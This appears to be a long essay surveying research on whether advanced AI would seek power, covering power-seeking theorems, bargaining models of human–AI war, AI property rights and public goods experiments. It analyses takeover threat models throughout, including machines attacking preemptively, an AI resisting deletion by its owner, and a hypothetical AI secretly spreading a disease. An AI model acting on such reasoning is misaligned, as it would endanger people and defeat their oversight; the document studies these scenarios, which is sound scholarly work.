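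Pessimists usually answer that it is hard to give machines the goals we intend. Thorstad agrees that some errors are likely, but says most would not be dangerous. For example, a system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would have the wrong goals without threatening humanity. He also cites a simple agent that was trained to open chests with keys but learned to collect keys for their own sake and ignore the chests. He expects such mistakes to become rarer as systems learn from a wider range of situations, and says no known example comes close to showing the kind of error that would lead to catastrophe.

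The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a machine that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test treatments. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, whether it would do this. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that a machine need not interpret instructions so literally. It is weaker evidence about what a machine would do if it had the power to act, because an agent, like Rawls's merely rational agent, can understand what people want without caring about it.

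Thorstad's criticism shows that the usefulness of power is not enough to predict a catastrophe, but not that capable machines will care enough about people to avoid causing one. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but warns that the claim may not help much in predicting behaviour. One difficulty is that an agent's options cannot always be ranked by how much power they offer. A politician offered either a fortune or a cabinet seat might not know which would make her more powerful until she had decided what she wanted to do.

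## What do the mathematical results on power-seeking prove?

The main theorems about power-seeking describe what an agent would probably do if we knew almost nothing about its goals. Proving such theorems requires a definition of power and a way to count goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) provides both, and most later theorems build on its final version, which appeared in 2021.

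### Counting goals

Turner and colleagues use a Markov decision process, a standard model in research on machines that learn from rewards. It consists of states, actions that lead from one state to another, sometimes with a random outcome, and a reward for being in each state. The rewards represent the agent's goal. A discount rate, γ, sets how much a reward at the next step counts compared with the same reward now.

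Suppose an agent can go left to state A, or go right and choose between states B, C and D. It stays forever in the state it chooses, and cares only about which state that is. Since we don't know its goal, we draw each state's reward independently from the same continuous distribution. Each state is then equally likely to have the highest reward. Three of the four are on the right, so going right is best with probability 3/4. This result doesn't require the agent to like power or even have a concept of it.

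Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as the agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals from there:

POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*(*s*, γ) is the largest total of discounted rewards the agent could collect starting from *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*. The average is over all the goals the agent might have. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent can't control where it starts, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

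If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, state A has a power of 1/2, the average reward. The junction on the right has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three rewards. Its power would be 2/3 if it had only two exits. These figures would change if the rewards followed another distribution, but the agent would still go right with probability 3/4.

The definition sometimes gives strange results. It implies that anyone who can buy a lottery ticket has the power to win, because some choice of numbers will win. Turner and colleagues therefore also describe a version that counts only the best course of action the agent knows about.

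Their main results do not depend on random goals. Take any goal, such as one that gives rewards of 10, 5, 3 and 0 to the four final states, and shuffle the rewards in every possible way. A gets the 10 in 6 of the 24 arrangements, and a state on the right gets it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove that if one state's options include a copy of another's, the state with more options has more power in at least as many arrangements as the other state does. Under some further conditions, the move that keeps more options open is also the best move in at least as many arrangements as the alternative.

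### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers worlds with a finite number of states where the agent always knows which state it is in and acts optimally. It also requires the larger set of options to contain an exact copy of the smaller one once we relabel the states. In the example, swapping the labels A and B is enough. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular chance events can make such a match hard to find.

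The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent cares only about its average reward over unlimited time. Once switched off, the agent stays off. If it could instead settle permanently in any of several other states, it does better in one of those under most arrangements of the rewards. In Pac-Man, for example, avoiding the ghosts is the better strategy under most possible reward functions, including many unrelated to the usual score.

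Even under these assumptions, seeking power is not always best. Turner and colleagues give a case in which one move leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first move is best for only a third of goals. A railway could produce the same numbers if trains ran from a central station to three towns and from a branch station to two of them. The central station offers more destinations, but a traveller bound for either of the two towns that both stations serve gets there sooner through the branch station.

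Turner and colleagues write that their results do not prove that superintelligent machines will seek power. They don't yet understand when seeking power would lead an agent to take it from others. They conjecture, however, that optimal agents that care about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

### Agents that are not optimal

Real machines rarely act optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. An agent is retargetable if changing its settings, such as the rewards used in its training, can redirect its behaviour.

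Suppose that each setting that sends an agent left has three rearrangements that send it right, and that no two of the original settings share a rearrangement. Then at least three times as many settings send the agent right as left. This is stronger than the earlier theorem, which guaranteed only that at least as many settings send it right as left. The result covers agents that learn by trial and error, but not an agent that goes left whatever its settings.

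Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player collects items such as keys and swords from a series of rooms. A learning program called DQN explored so poorly that it never left the first room, and no choice of rewards for the items could have made it leave. A better explorer might stay in the first room if keys were worth more than swords, and leave to find a sword if swords were worth more. Turner and Tadepalli expect training methods to become more retargetable as they improve, and speculate that these methods will eventually produce agents that seek power over people.

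But if changing the rewards can redirect an agent towards power, it can also redirect the agent away from it. A designer who can choose the settings isn't bound by the behaviour that most settings would produce. Turner and colleagues grant that designers usually try to specify good rewards. They still warn that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage a harmful kind of power-seeking, but the theorems don't establish how hard it is.

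### Which choices do random desires favour?

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024, first circulated as *Instrumental Convergence?*), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks which of Bostrom's convergent goals an agent would pursue if its desires were random. His agent, Sia, assigns a number to every way the world could turn out. Gallow draws these numbers at random under three conditions. Every world has the same expected value for her, her value for a world is as likely to be a given amount above that average as below it, and her values for different worlds are drawn independently.

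If Sia chooses between two acts and has no choices afterwards, she is equally likely to prefer either, however different their consequences. If going right in the earlier example put her in B, C or D at random, it would be best with probability 1/2 instead of 3/4. So going right is favoured in that example because she can choose later, not because more outcomes are possible there.

Gallow finds three biases in more complicated decisions. One is that when Sia has three or more options and her values follow a normal distribution, she is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. A gamble's value is the average of several worlds' values, so it tends to be closer to the middle than the value of a single world and is less often the highest. If two acts have certain results and a third is a coin toss between two other worlds, she chooses the coin toss about 30 per cent of the time and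 each of the others about 35 per cent.

She is also biased towards keeping her present desires. Suppose she can change them before choosing between two prizes, and her new desires would make her choose the second prize. If she keeps her present desires, she can choose the better of two possible worlds, whereas changing them leads to only one. If the values she assigns to these three worlds all come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times in three.

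The last bias is towards choices that allow more choices later, and it is clearest in agents that settle on a complete plan and stick to it. Suppose Sia sees a new prize each day for ten days and must take exactly one. Nine of her ten possible plans begin with waiting. If all the plans leave equally little to chance, the probability that she waits on the first day is 90 per cent.

Only one of Bostrom's five convergent goals, preserving one's goals, appears among these biases. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, greater intelligence, better technology or more resources. Becoming more intelligent might even leave more to chance, because Sia wouldn't know what her improved self would choose.

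Gallow treats the values of different worlds as independent, so we can't infer from Sia's love of a world with a million paperclips whether she would like one with a million and one. Few recognisable goals are like this. An agent that wanted paperclips would value similar worlds similarly, and might have reasons to acquire wire and factories that a typical Sia would not have. Gallow's results show how little we can conclude about an agent when we don't know what it desires, but they may understate what we can conclude when we know it has a fairly simple goal.

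### When is one position more powerful than another?

Tarsney doesn't make the independence assumption. He assumes only that the agent maximises the expected value of the outcome and isn't indifferent between all outcomes, that we can't rule out any goal, and that we have no reason to think the agent favours one outcome over another.

He calls a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes a lottery. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries, and Tarsney defines "wider" in four ways. For each, he proves how strongly an agent with a random goal would favour the more powerful position:

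| A position is more powerful if it offers | How often a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| All the lotteries the other offers, and more | More than half the time |
| A range that extends beyond the other's in every direction | With probability 1 |
| All the other's lotteries and more, after we relabel the outcomes | At least half the time |
| A range that extends beyond the other's in every direction, after we relabel the outcomes | More than half the time |

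A book token, for example, gives its owner an extra option, but only people who want a book will care. By contrast, almost any agent would accept at least a small risk to get enough money to improve their chances of getting anything they might want.

Tarsney thinks this partly vindicates the claim that survival is a convergent goal, because an agent that stays alive can usually do nothing and so bring about whatever would have followed its death. Gallow does not get this result, because his worlds are detailed enough to include the agent's own choices. A world where Sia does nothing differs from one where Sia is dead, and Sia might prefer to be dead. The disagreement is partly about whether an agent might care how an outcome comes about.

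Many positions cannot be ranked by power in any of these ways. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and two positions. In the first position, an agent can rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that values one outcome at 0 and the rest at 1 does better in the first position, where its expected value is 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 does better in the second, where its expected value is 1/2 rather than 1/3.

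Each agent prefers the kind of power that suits its goals. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will do, unless we know more about how they came to have their goals.

The prediction is strongest when an agent could gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected value could do better than having such power. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive, so an agent with a good chance of getting it would usually be tempted to try. The exceptions are agents that already have very good prospects or would lose a lot by trying.

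Tarsney contrasts this with a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people cannot hope for absolute power. Seeking power there is usually risky and may mean giving up a quiet private life. Knowing that power is a convergent goal may then be of little help in predicting what agents will do. On this view, the danger depends heavily on what an agent can have without seizing anything, as it does in Sharadin's objection to Bostrom.

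### From keeping options to catastrophe

Thorstad argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), and again in 2026, that the theorems do not support warnings of catastrophe. One problem is that Turner and colleagues use "power" for the ability to achieve goals of any kind, so an agent that wants to save the whales seeks power in this sense. An agent can also avoid being switched off without harming anyone. To conclude that it would disempower humanity, we need to know what it wants to do while it is on.

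Thorstad also questions counting states. He imagines replacing the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If A is the off state in the earlier example and we replace it with nine Dreamland states, then nine of the twelve final states are on the left, so a random agent goes left with probability 3/4.

If the number of states is a good guide to behaviour, people could make such agents safe by building a large enough Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would see the different ways of counting sheep as much alike, the number of states is little help in predicting whether it would accept being switched off.

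Defenders of the theorems could answer that we should count only the differences an agent cares about. Most goals that people would give a machine concern the outside world. A machine with such a goal would value all outcomes in Dreamland about equally but would distinguish between many outcomes outside it. This answer is reasonable, but it relies on an assumption about the machine's goals, and the theorems were supposed to hold without one.

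Thorstad's other objection is that agents act on the values they have, not on rearrangements of them. He imagines that he could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these options at 1, −100, −150 and −500. If we shuffle the four numbers, a crime gets the highest value in 18 of the 24 arrangements, but we wouldn't conclude from this that he is probably a criminal, or that only luck has made him harmless.

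Defenders can reply that we know much more about how people acquire their values than about how reliably training will shape a machine's values. Thorstad thinks a superintelligent machine could learn morality far from perfectly and still conclude that it should shut down rather than disempower humanity. He may be right, but the theorems cannot settle this because they do not model how an agent acquires its values.

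Tarsney points out that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough reason to worry. The theorems support that concern only to the extent that training leaves a machine's goals close to random, and Tarsney does not claim that training will do so.

### Models with only one agent

None of these theorems includes a second agent that pursues its own goals. In the models used by Turner and colleagues, Gallow and Tarsney, other people can appear only as part of the agent's circumstances, like the weather. A model that Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published in 2015 does include humanity, but the people in it never resist the agent or offer to trade. The agent moves resources between regions of the universe, one of which contains the people. If it doesn't care about that region, it takes the region's resources whenever it gains by doing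 so. Thorstad adds that designers could make the agent care a great deal about the human region, and it would then move resources there.

An institution can still appear in such models as a change in where actions lead. Suppose an agent that obeys the law can choose between 3 final states. If it tries to seize power and succeeds, it can choose between 99 others. If the authorities stop it, they lock it up, which is a single state with no way out. Suppose also that the rewards are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The proportion of random agents that would attempt a seizure depends on how many attempts the authorities stop:

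| Attempts stopped | Random agents that would try |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Half | 46% |
| 90% | 28% |
| All | 25% |

The theorems predict widespread rebellion if nobody enforces the law and widespread obedience if somebody does, but they don't establish how much enforcement there will be. They therefore give no general reason to think that most agents living under institutions would break the rules.

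However, a quarter of random agents would try to seize power even if they were certain to fail, because they prefer being locked up to anything they could get by obeying. Punishment deters only agents that dislike it, so we can't design a penalty without assuming something about what people want.

Because the models contain no other agents, they also can't show whether more power for one agent means less for another. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that each could get any topping by asking for it. Each has absolute power over the order without reducing anyone else's. If they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, more power for one would mean less for the others. Tarsney leaves open when agents with random goals would have reason to disempower others.

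The table also treats the authorities' success rate as fixed, but an agent planning to seize power might first bribe the police or persuade them that resistance was hopeless. The officers in the earlier coup example refused their orders only if they expected their colleagues to refuse too. A model with one agent can include their refusal only if the theorist decides in advance what the officers will do.

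## Would a much stronger agent have reason to cooperate?

Agents who can hurt each other have a reason to cooperate, and Hobbes thought this applied to all human beings. In *Leviathan*, he observes that the weakest man is strong enough to kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. Even a champion wrestler who would win any fair fight can be killed in his sleep, so he gains from a law against murder.

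In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagines rational creatures living among people but so weak in body and mind that they could never resist, or make anyone feel their resentment. He thinks people should treat such creatures gently, out of humanity, but would owe them no justice. He adds that Europeans felt so superior to the Indians that they imagined the Indians were such creatures, and threw off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. His example shows that a stronger party can find it convenient to decide that it owes the weaker one nothing.

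Rawls, following Hume, described the conditions that make rules of justice both possible and necessary, which he called the circumstances of justice. Resources are moderately scarce, and people have conflicting aims but can gain by cooperating. They are also similar enough in strength that nobody can dominate the rest. This rough equality allows for large differences in wealth and talent, as long as the others, acting together, could still stop whoever was ahead. Glaucon's strong man, whom nobody can stop, falls outside these conditions.

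### People with nothing to offer or threaten

Without rough equality, a contract for mutual advantage may leave out people such as the severely disabled. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eva Kittay objects that such a contract would also tend to undervalue the needs of those who care for them.

Some philosophers have tried to include disabled people without giving up mutual advantage. Lawrence Becker pointed out in 2005 that many disabled people already contribute, and that others could if society adapted workplaces or paid for rehabilitation, which would benefit everyone. For those who could never contribute, he proposed an insurance scheme that would provide decent care to anyone who needed it.

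Healthy people are hard to persuade to join a shared insurance scheme. Suppose a tenth of the population needs care costing £10,000 a year, and everyone else has a 1 per cent chance of needing it next year. Covering everyone at an equal premium would cost £1,090 each, but the healthy could insure one another for £100 each. Behind a veil of ignorance, they would have to consider that they might already need care. Self-interested people who know they are healthy have no such reason to pay the extra £990.

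Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers suggested, also in 2005, that people who depend on others can contribute trust. By putting aside their fear of neglect, they help create a climate in which everyone can do less to enforce agreements. This may be true among people who need to trust one another, but an agent that can take what it wants from others has little use for their trust.

Andrew Cohen has argued that a contract can protect even animals. Suppose Bob will deal with Jane only if she agrees not to harm his dog, Rosko. If she agrees, she has a duty to Rosko, although he offers her nothing. Rosko is protected only as long as Bob cares about him and Jane needs Bob. People living among much stronger machines might be protected in the same way if one of the machines cared about them and the others needed its cooperation. But that machine's goals would have to include human welfare, so convergent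 instrumental reasons alone would not produce the arrangement.

### The bargaining model of war

Agents who have good reason to reach a settlement sometimes fight anyway. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states would go to war, since war destroys things they could have shared. Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* starts from Fearon's answer, the bargaining model, and applies it to AI.

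Suppose North and South dispute a territory worth 1. Each has an even chance of winning it in a war, and each would lose 0.1 from the fighting whether or not it won. Each can therefore expect 0.4 from war (half of 1, minus 0.1). Any agreement that gives North between 0.4 and 0.6 also leaves South with at least 0.4, so neither does better by fighting. This range is 0.2 wide, which equals their combined losses from the fighting.

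Very unequal sides also have room to agree. If North has a 99 per cent chance of winning and would lose only 0.01 in the fighting, it expects 0.98 from war. South can then get at most 0.02 by negotiating, but it would still do better to accept, because it would lose more in the fighting than it could expect to win. Such a peace is close to surrender, and North can return next year to demand more. As in Nash's theory of bargaining, the terms depend on what each side would get without an agreement.

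War may break out if the two sides disagree about who would win. If North puts its own chance at 80 per cent and South puts its own at 60 per cent, then after allowing for the losses of war they expect fighting to bring them 0.7 and 0.5 of the territory's value. No division of the territory can give them both that much. Comparing evidence may not settle the disagreement, because each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get better terms.

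Even if humans and machines agree on all the facts, they may not trust each other to keep a bargain. Suppose they dispute resources that yield 1 unit a year for ten years. In a war now, each side would have an even chance of controlling all 10 units and would lose 1 unit in the fighting, so each expects 4. An equal division would give them 5 each. But both sides know that in a year the humans' chance of winning will drop to 10 per cent.

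The machines could then expect 7.1 units from a war over the remaining nine years (90 per cent of 9, minus 1), so the humans could get at most 1.9 by negotiating. Even if the machines let them have the whole of the first year's unit, the humans would get at most 2.9 in total. They do better to attack now, which gives them an expected 4. The machines would promise them 5 to prevent this, but would have no reason to keep the promise once they were stronger.

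Bostrom warned that a machine might cooperate with people only until it was strong enough to stop cooperating. People who expect this have a reason to attack first, and a machine that foresees their attack has a reason to attack before they do.

A smaller shift in power need not lead to war. If the humans' chance of winning fell only to 45 per cent and stayed there, they could count on at least 3.05 units in the later years, because they could expect that much from fighting. With the first year's unit, they would have 4.05, slightly more than they expect from attacking now. Fearon argued that rational agents may be able to avoid war by bargaining when power shifts gradually, so Goldstein worries most about sudden shifts.

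### War between humans and machines

Goldstein considers machines that have goals in conflict with ours, reason strategically and have roughly human-level power. His analysis depends on the last condition. Much weaker machines would pose little risk, and he says that models of strategic conflict do not apply to humans stepping on anthills, because the stronger side loses almost nothing by fighting when the difference in power is so large. So his conclusions do not cover the far more powerful machines that worry Bostrom most.

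Within these limits, Goldstein thinks war would be unusually likely. Humans and machines would struggle to agree on who would win, because no such war has taken place and tests of AI systems do not translate into odds of victory. Biological weapons might not affect machines, and it is hard to predict how machines would fight. People might also be overconfident because they assumed machines would always be docile.

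Power could also shift suddenly, because more data and computing power sometimes produce abrupt jumps in what AI systems can do, and machines may learn to improve themselves. Some compromises would also change the balance of power. If machines accepted an off-switch, for example, they would become easier to defeat, and people could then demand further concessions. The same problem arises when two countries dispute high ground that would give either a military advantage.

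Goldstein's third concern is how far a war would escalate once it had begun. He uses these payoffs:

| | Machines limit the war | Machines fight a total war |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans limit the war** | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| **Humans fight a total war** | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

Each side does better by showing restraint if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies coordinate on restraint using focal points, which are conspicuous lines that each expects the other to respect, such as a river or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. These work best when both sides have something similar to protect. Machines might have no civilians or cities for us to spare in return for their sparing ours, and their data centres might be inside human cities.

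Some of Goldstein's remedies address these causes directly. He recommends measuring AI systems' capabilities better, limiting how fast they improve, and designing them to analyse evidence as people do. To supply focal points, he suggests creating a state for machines in a place such as Antarctica, or publishing a list that matches each human city with a cluster of computers. He also proposes including machines in democratic institutions, since democracies rarely fight one another.

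Some of the remedies conflict. Goldstein also suggests building machines that think in very different ways, so that they find it hard to unite against people. But machines that all analysed evidence as people do could coordinate more easily with one another as well as with us. Giving the machines a state of their own, with a border to defend, would also give them a base from which to organise.

### Contracts for machines

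Goldstein also suggests making peace more valuable through trade. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) develops this into a proposal for legal reform. Under current law, an AI system is its owner's property. If its goals differ from the owner's, the owner has reason to replace it with a more useful system, and the AI has reason to resist.

Salib and Goldstein model this conflict with the earlier prisoner's dilemma payoffs multiplied by a thousand. Each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks, but a side that attacks alone gets 5,000, so both attack and get 1,000 each. Threatening to punish the machine does not deter it, because it already expects its owner to delete it.

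Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be deleted would be a fragile solution, because people would lose whatever the machine gained. Suppose people could get 5,000 by exploiting an obedient machine. To make obeying better for the machine than rebelling, they would have to let it keep more than 1,000, which would still leave them with up to 4,000. But if exploitation were worth only 3,999, the same concession would leave them with less than 2,999. They would then do better to leave the machine alone and take 3,000, but a machine left alone does best to attack. People might also withdraw the right later.

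Salib and Goldstein would instead let machines make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damaged them or their property, as companies can. A machine might develop a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own goals. Both sides would gain from the exchange, so people would have a reason to keep respecting the machine's rights. A court could enforce a series of small contracts like this one, but not a contract not to go to war, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it.

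In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has gained 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could get from a successful attack. The calculation ignores discounting, which they say would generally just increase the number of trades needed. But if the discount is large enough, no number of trades will do. If each trade counts for *w* times as much as the one before, trading forever is worth 3/(1 − *w*), which is more than 5,000 only if *w* is above 0.9994. That threshold corresponds to about a 20 per cent chance each year that the relationship will end if there is one trade a day, and only about 3 per cent if there is one a week.

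Expected future trade, rather than past trade, can give a machine reason to hold back today. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a known last round could undo cooperation, so Salib and Goldstein assume that nobody knows when the trading will end.

Even when trade is worth more than conquest, each side has reason to trade only if it thinks the other is likely enough to be peaceful. If future trade is worth 6,000, a machine must think people are at least 50 per cent likely to trade too. If it is worth 10,000, about 17 per cent is enough. Salib and Goldstein think that granting the rights would help by showing machines that people intended to cooperate.

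Rights also give a machine something to lose, so a court could punish it with a fine or a ban from certain business, in proportion to the offence. Salib and Goldstein would use such penalties to stop machines from buying weapons or improving themselves without supervision. They think rights to privacy, self-improvement or reproduction would probably make people less safe. They leave open whether machines should vote.

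Most machines with human-level power would have some reason to accept a system of property rights. Even one that cared only about making paperclips would usually make more of them by buying wire than by stealing it, because the police might shut it down. But it might do better by committing a crime that goes undetected. Suppose it owns 100 units of wealth and could double them by secretly spreading a disease that affects only humans. If it has a 30 per cent chance of being caught and losing everything, committing the crime would leave it with 140 units on average. People cannot bargain with it to prevent this, because they do not know about the plan. The chance of detection would have to be above 50 per cent to deter the machine, so policing would still be necessary under property rights.

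### Would people still have anything to sell?

Trade can restrain machines only while people have something useful to offer them. Salib and Goldstein expect that machines will eventually do every valuable task more efficiently than people, but argue that trade could continue because of comparative advantage, the ability to do a job while giving up less than someone else would. In their example, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could prepare her own return in half an hour, while an accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer is faster, but hiring the accountant saves her $200 because half an hour of her time is worth $500.

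A machine devoted to finding prime numbers might pay people to maintain its computers, even if it could do the work better itself. Salib and Goldstein argue that greater ability could make this bargain more valuable, because the machine would find more primes in each hour of computing it didn't spend on repairs. This works if the machine is short of something that people hardly use, such as advanced computer chips. But if it is short of energy, which people need to live, it has a reason to take the energy and let them die.

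A machine that gains from trade could gain more from theft. Suppose a technician's work saves a machine £10 a day, while the land and power that support her could run equipment worth £50 a day to it. Comparative advantage explains why the machine would employ her rather than ignore her, but not why it would employ her rather than take her land.

Salib and Goldstein accept that a powerful enough machine would have no reason to cooperate. It could win with almost no losses, before people had time to destroy anything it wanted, and would lose little by ending trade. They think a machine would have to be extremely powerful to be in this position, and that the law could slow its progress towards that level of power. But trade may speed that progress up. In the earlier example of a sudden shift in power, humans could expect 4 units from war and at most 2.9 from peace. For them to choose peace,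 trade would have to give them at least 1.1 more units, and they would need to be confident that the machines would not take those units too.

Salib and Goldstein also suggest that people could deter conquest by building an emergency system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if machines attacked. If a machine had a 99 per cent chance of winning, but the system would destroy 30 per cent of what it hoped to seize, it could expect only about 69 per cent of the disputed resources from a war, even if it lost nothing else in the fighting. People could therefore demand up to 31 per cent in a settlement. Like Hobbes's weakest man, they would be relying on their ability to do damage, and this might keep the peace for longer than trade would, provided the machine could not disable the system first.

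Evidence suggests that trade discourages violence between human groups. Salib and Goldstein cite research by Saumitra Jha, who found less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had historically traded. In an experiment that Jha ran with Moses Shayo, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But these groups were far closer to each other in strength than people would be to a vastly stronger machine.

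### Who could rewrite the rules?

Property rights protect a weaker party only while those who could abolish them choose not to. Salib and Goldstein admit that contracts between people and machines cannot credibly stop either side from capturing or destroying the courts. They point out that foreign companies usually keep their property in countries where they have no vote, because a government that taxed them ruinously would lose the benefits of their trade. This is reassuring for people only as long as machines value trade with them.

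Even a valuable trading partner may not be safe. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which confiscated the assets of wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and used the money to find more victims. This badly harmed Portugal's trade, but the Inquisition profited. Machines might likewise gain overall from trade with humans, while some of them could gain more by robbing particular people.

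Machines might also unite to take everything that people own, as Kant's sixty devils might rob the other forty. Each machine would then have to consider how its successors might treat it. If newer machines will overtake today's, today's machines have a reason to support a general rule against robbing the weak, just as young people have a reason to support decent treatment of the old. But they could equally well adopt a rule that protected only machines. The rule would protect people only if machines had a reason to include them, such as a fear that a machine that betrayed humans would also betray other machines.

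Machines might have less reason to attack people as people became weaker and less of an obstacle. Modern states, for example, rarely see hunter-gatherers as a threat. But people destroy many wild animals that are no threat either, by clearing the forests where they live. Unlike wild animals, people could negotiate and might use technology to increase their own abilities, but neither would help much if the machines needed the land and had nothing to fear from taking it.

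In *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, Mossakowski and Grass (2026) argue that people will be unable to enforce any equilibrium once machines surpass them. They compare an arrangement that rests only on strategy to Kant's armistice, which is unstable unless the parties also accept a duty to keep the peace. They therefore want machines to develop their own norms, through a process they compare to raising a child. People would begin with strong guidance and gradually hand over decisions as the machine proved cooperative.

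Totschnig argued in 2025 that humans and machines able to destroy each other could end up at war even if both were well disposed. He concludes that people should surrender first if they think the machine is reasonably likely to be cooperative. Mossakowski and Grass object that this treats the whole relationship as a single choice between attack and surrender. They think people could build trust over time and interest machines in distinctively human qualities, such as creativity and unpredictability.

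Surrendering first would be dangerous because people could not reverse it if they had misjudged the machine. A gradual transfer of power gives them more chances to notice a mistake. But a machine that intended to seize control later would also have a reason to cooperate while people were deciding how much power to give it. If machines are to keep the peace because they find people interesting, their goals must already include something that people can provide. Mossakowski and Grass acknowledge that it remains open whether machines can develop cooperative preferences that are more than strategic.

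## How do people and AI agents behave under institutions?

Economists study how people respond to rules by paying volunteers to play games under them. One of the most common games is the public goods game, a prisoner's dilemma for a group. In a typical version, four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common pool. Every token in the pool pays 0.4 tokens to each player, so contributing a token earns the group 1.6 but leaves the contributor 0.6 worse off. Each player ends up with 32 tokens if all four contribute everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. A player who keeps everything while the other three contribute everything gets 44 and leaves them with 24 each.

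### Paying to punish

In *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter had 240 students play this game for six rounds with punishment and six without. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what the others had contributed and could then spend tokens to punish them, with each token taking three from the target. The groups changed every round and nobody met the same person twice, so a punisher could not gain if the target behaved better later.

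Purely self-interested players would never punish under these rules and, knowing this, would not contribute either. When students could not punish, they came close to that prediction, with 59 per cent contributing nothing in the last round. When they could punish, 78 per cent contributed at least 15 of their 20 tokens in the last round. More than four in five students punished at least once, and they mostly punished people who had contributed less than average. When Fehr and Gächter asked students how they would feel about a free rider, many reported strong anger.

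The rules made punishment possible, anger at unfairness led some people to pay to punish, and self-interest explains why the threat of punishment worked on the others. If all the players had been purely self-interested, nobody would have enforced the rules.

The group also loses four tokens for every one a player spends on punishment. In 2008, Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton compared games of ten and fifty rounds. In the short games, the losses from punishment outweighed the gains from cooperation. In the long ones, players earned more when punishment was allowed, because they rarely needed to use it once people cooperated.

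### Punishing the generous

In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter reported on a ten-round version with fixed groups, which 1,120 participants played under the same rules in 16 cities. With punishment available, people contributed an average of 18 tokens out of 20 in Boston and fewer than 6 in Athens.

The difference came largely from whom people punished. People punished free riders in every city, but in some cities they also punished those who had contributed as much as they had, or more. Revenge seems to explain part of this, since in several cities people who had been punished in one round punished high contributors more in the next. Punishing people who had contributed as much or more was more common where the rule of law was weak and where surveys found more tolerance of tax evasion and fare dodging. The participants were mostly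 students, so the averages are poor evidence about whole nations. The correlation also does not show whether weak courts encourage the behaviour or result from it.

Self-interest cannot explain these differences, because self-interested players would not punish anyone in the final round in any city. An institution that lets people punish one another only gives more force to their existing views about what deserves punishment. It supported cooperation in Boston, but elsewhere it could penalize people for being generous.

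### Choosing rules with sanctions

People may also choose which rules to live under. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach tested this in *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006) with 84 participants, who played 30 rounds in populations of twelve. At the start of each round, each participant chose to join either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group without sanctions.

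Only about a third of the participants chose the group with sanctions at first. Early on, free riders in the group without sanctions did better than contributors who paid to punish. But contributions in the group without sanctions soon collapsed, and its members began to leave. By the end, 93 per cent of the participants had chosen the group with sanctions, where nearly everyone contributed nearly everything they had.

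Self-interest can explain most of the migration to the group with sanctions, since people could earn more there. It explains less well why the group's first members paid to punish others, or why many newcomers began doing the same. The group needed some members who cared about fairness before it could offer the higher earnings that attracted others.

This is good evidence that people will keep demanding rules, and even seek them out, once they see the benefits. It is weaker evidence that they will agree on fair terms, because all the players started with the same number of tokens, which made equal contributions an obvious standard. Players could also leave a group they disliked, and none had to bargain with someone who controlled a resource they needed.

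### Traders who choose at random

In some institutions, the participants' motives hardly matter. In 1993, the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder compared human traders with simple programs that chose their prices at random. Both traded in a double auction, where buyers call out bids, sellers call out asking prices, and a trade takes place whenever a bid meets an ask. In one version, a budget rule stopped the programs from trading at a loss, so a buyer who valued a unit at 100 bid a random amount up to 100, and a seller whose unit cost 60 asked for a random amount above 60.

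On average, these random traders captured about 99 per cent of the possible gains from trade, roughly as much as the human traders. Without the budget rule, programs did much worse, and in one of the five markets they captured less than half of the gains.

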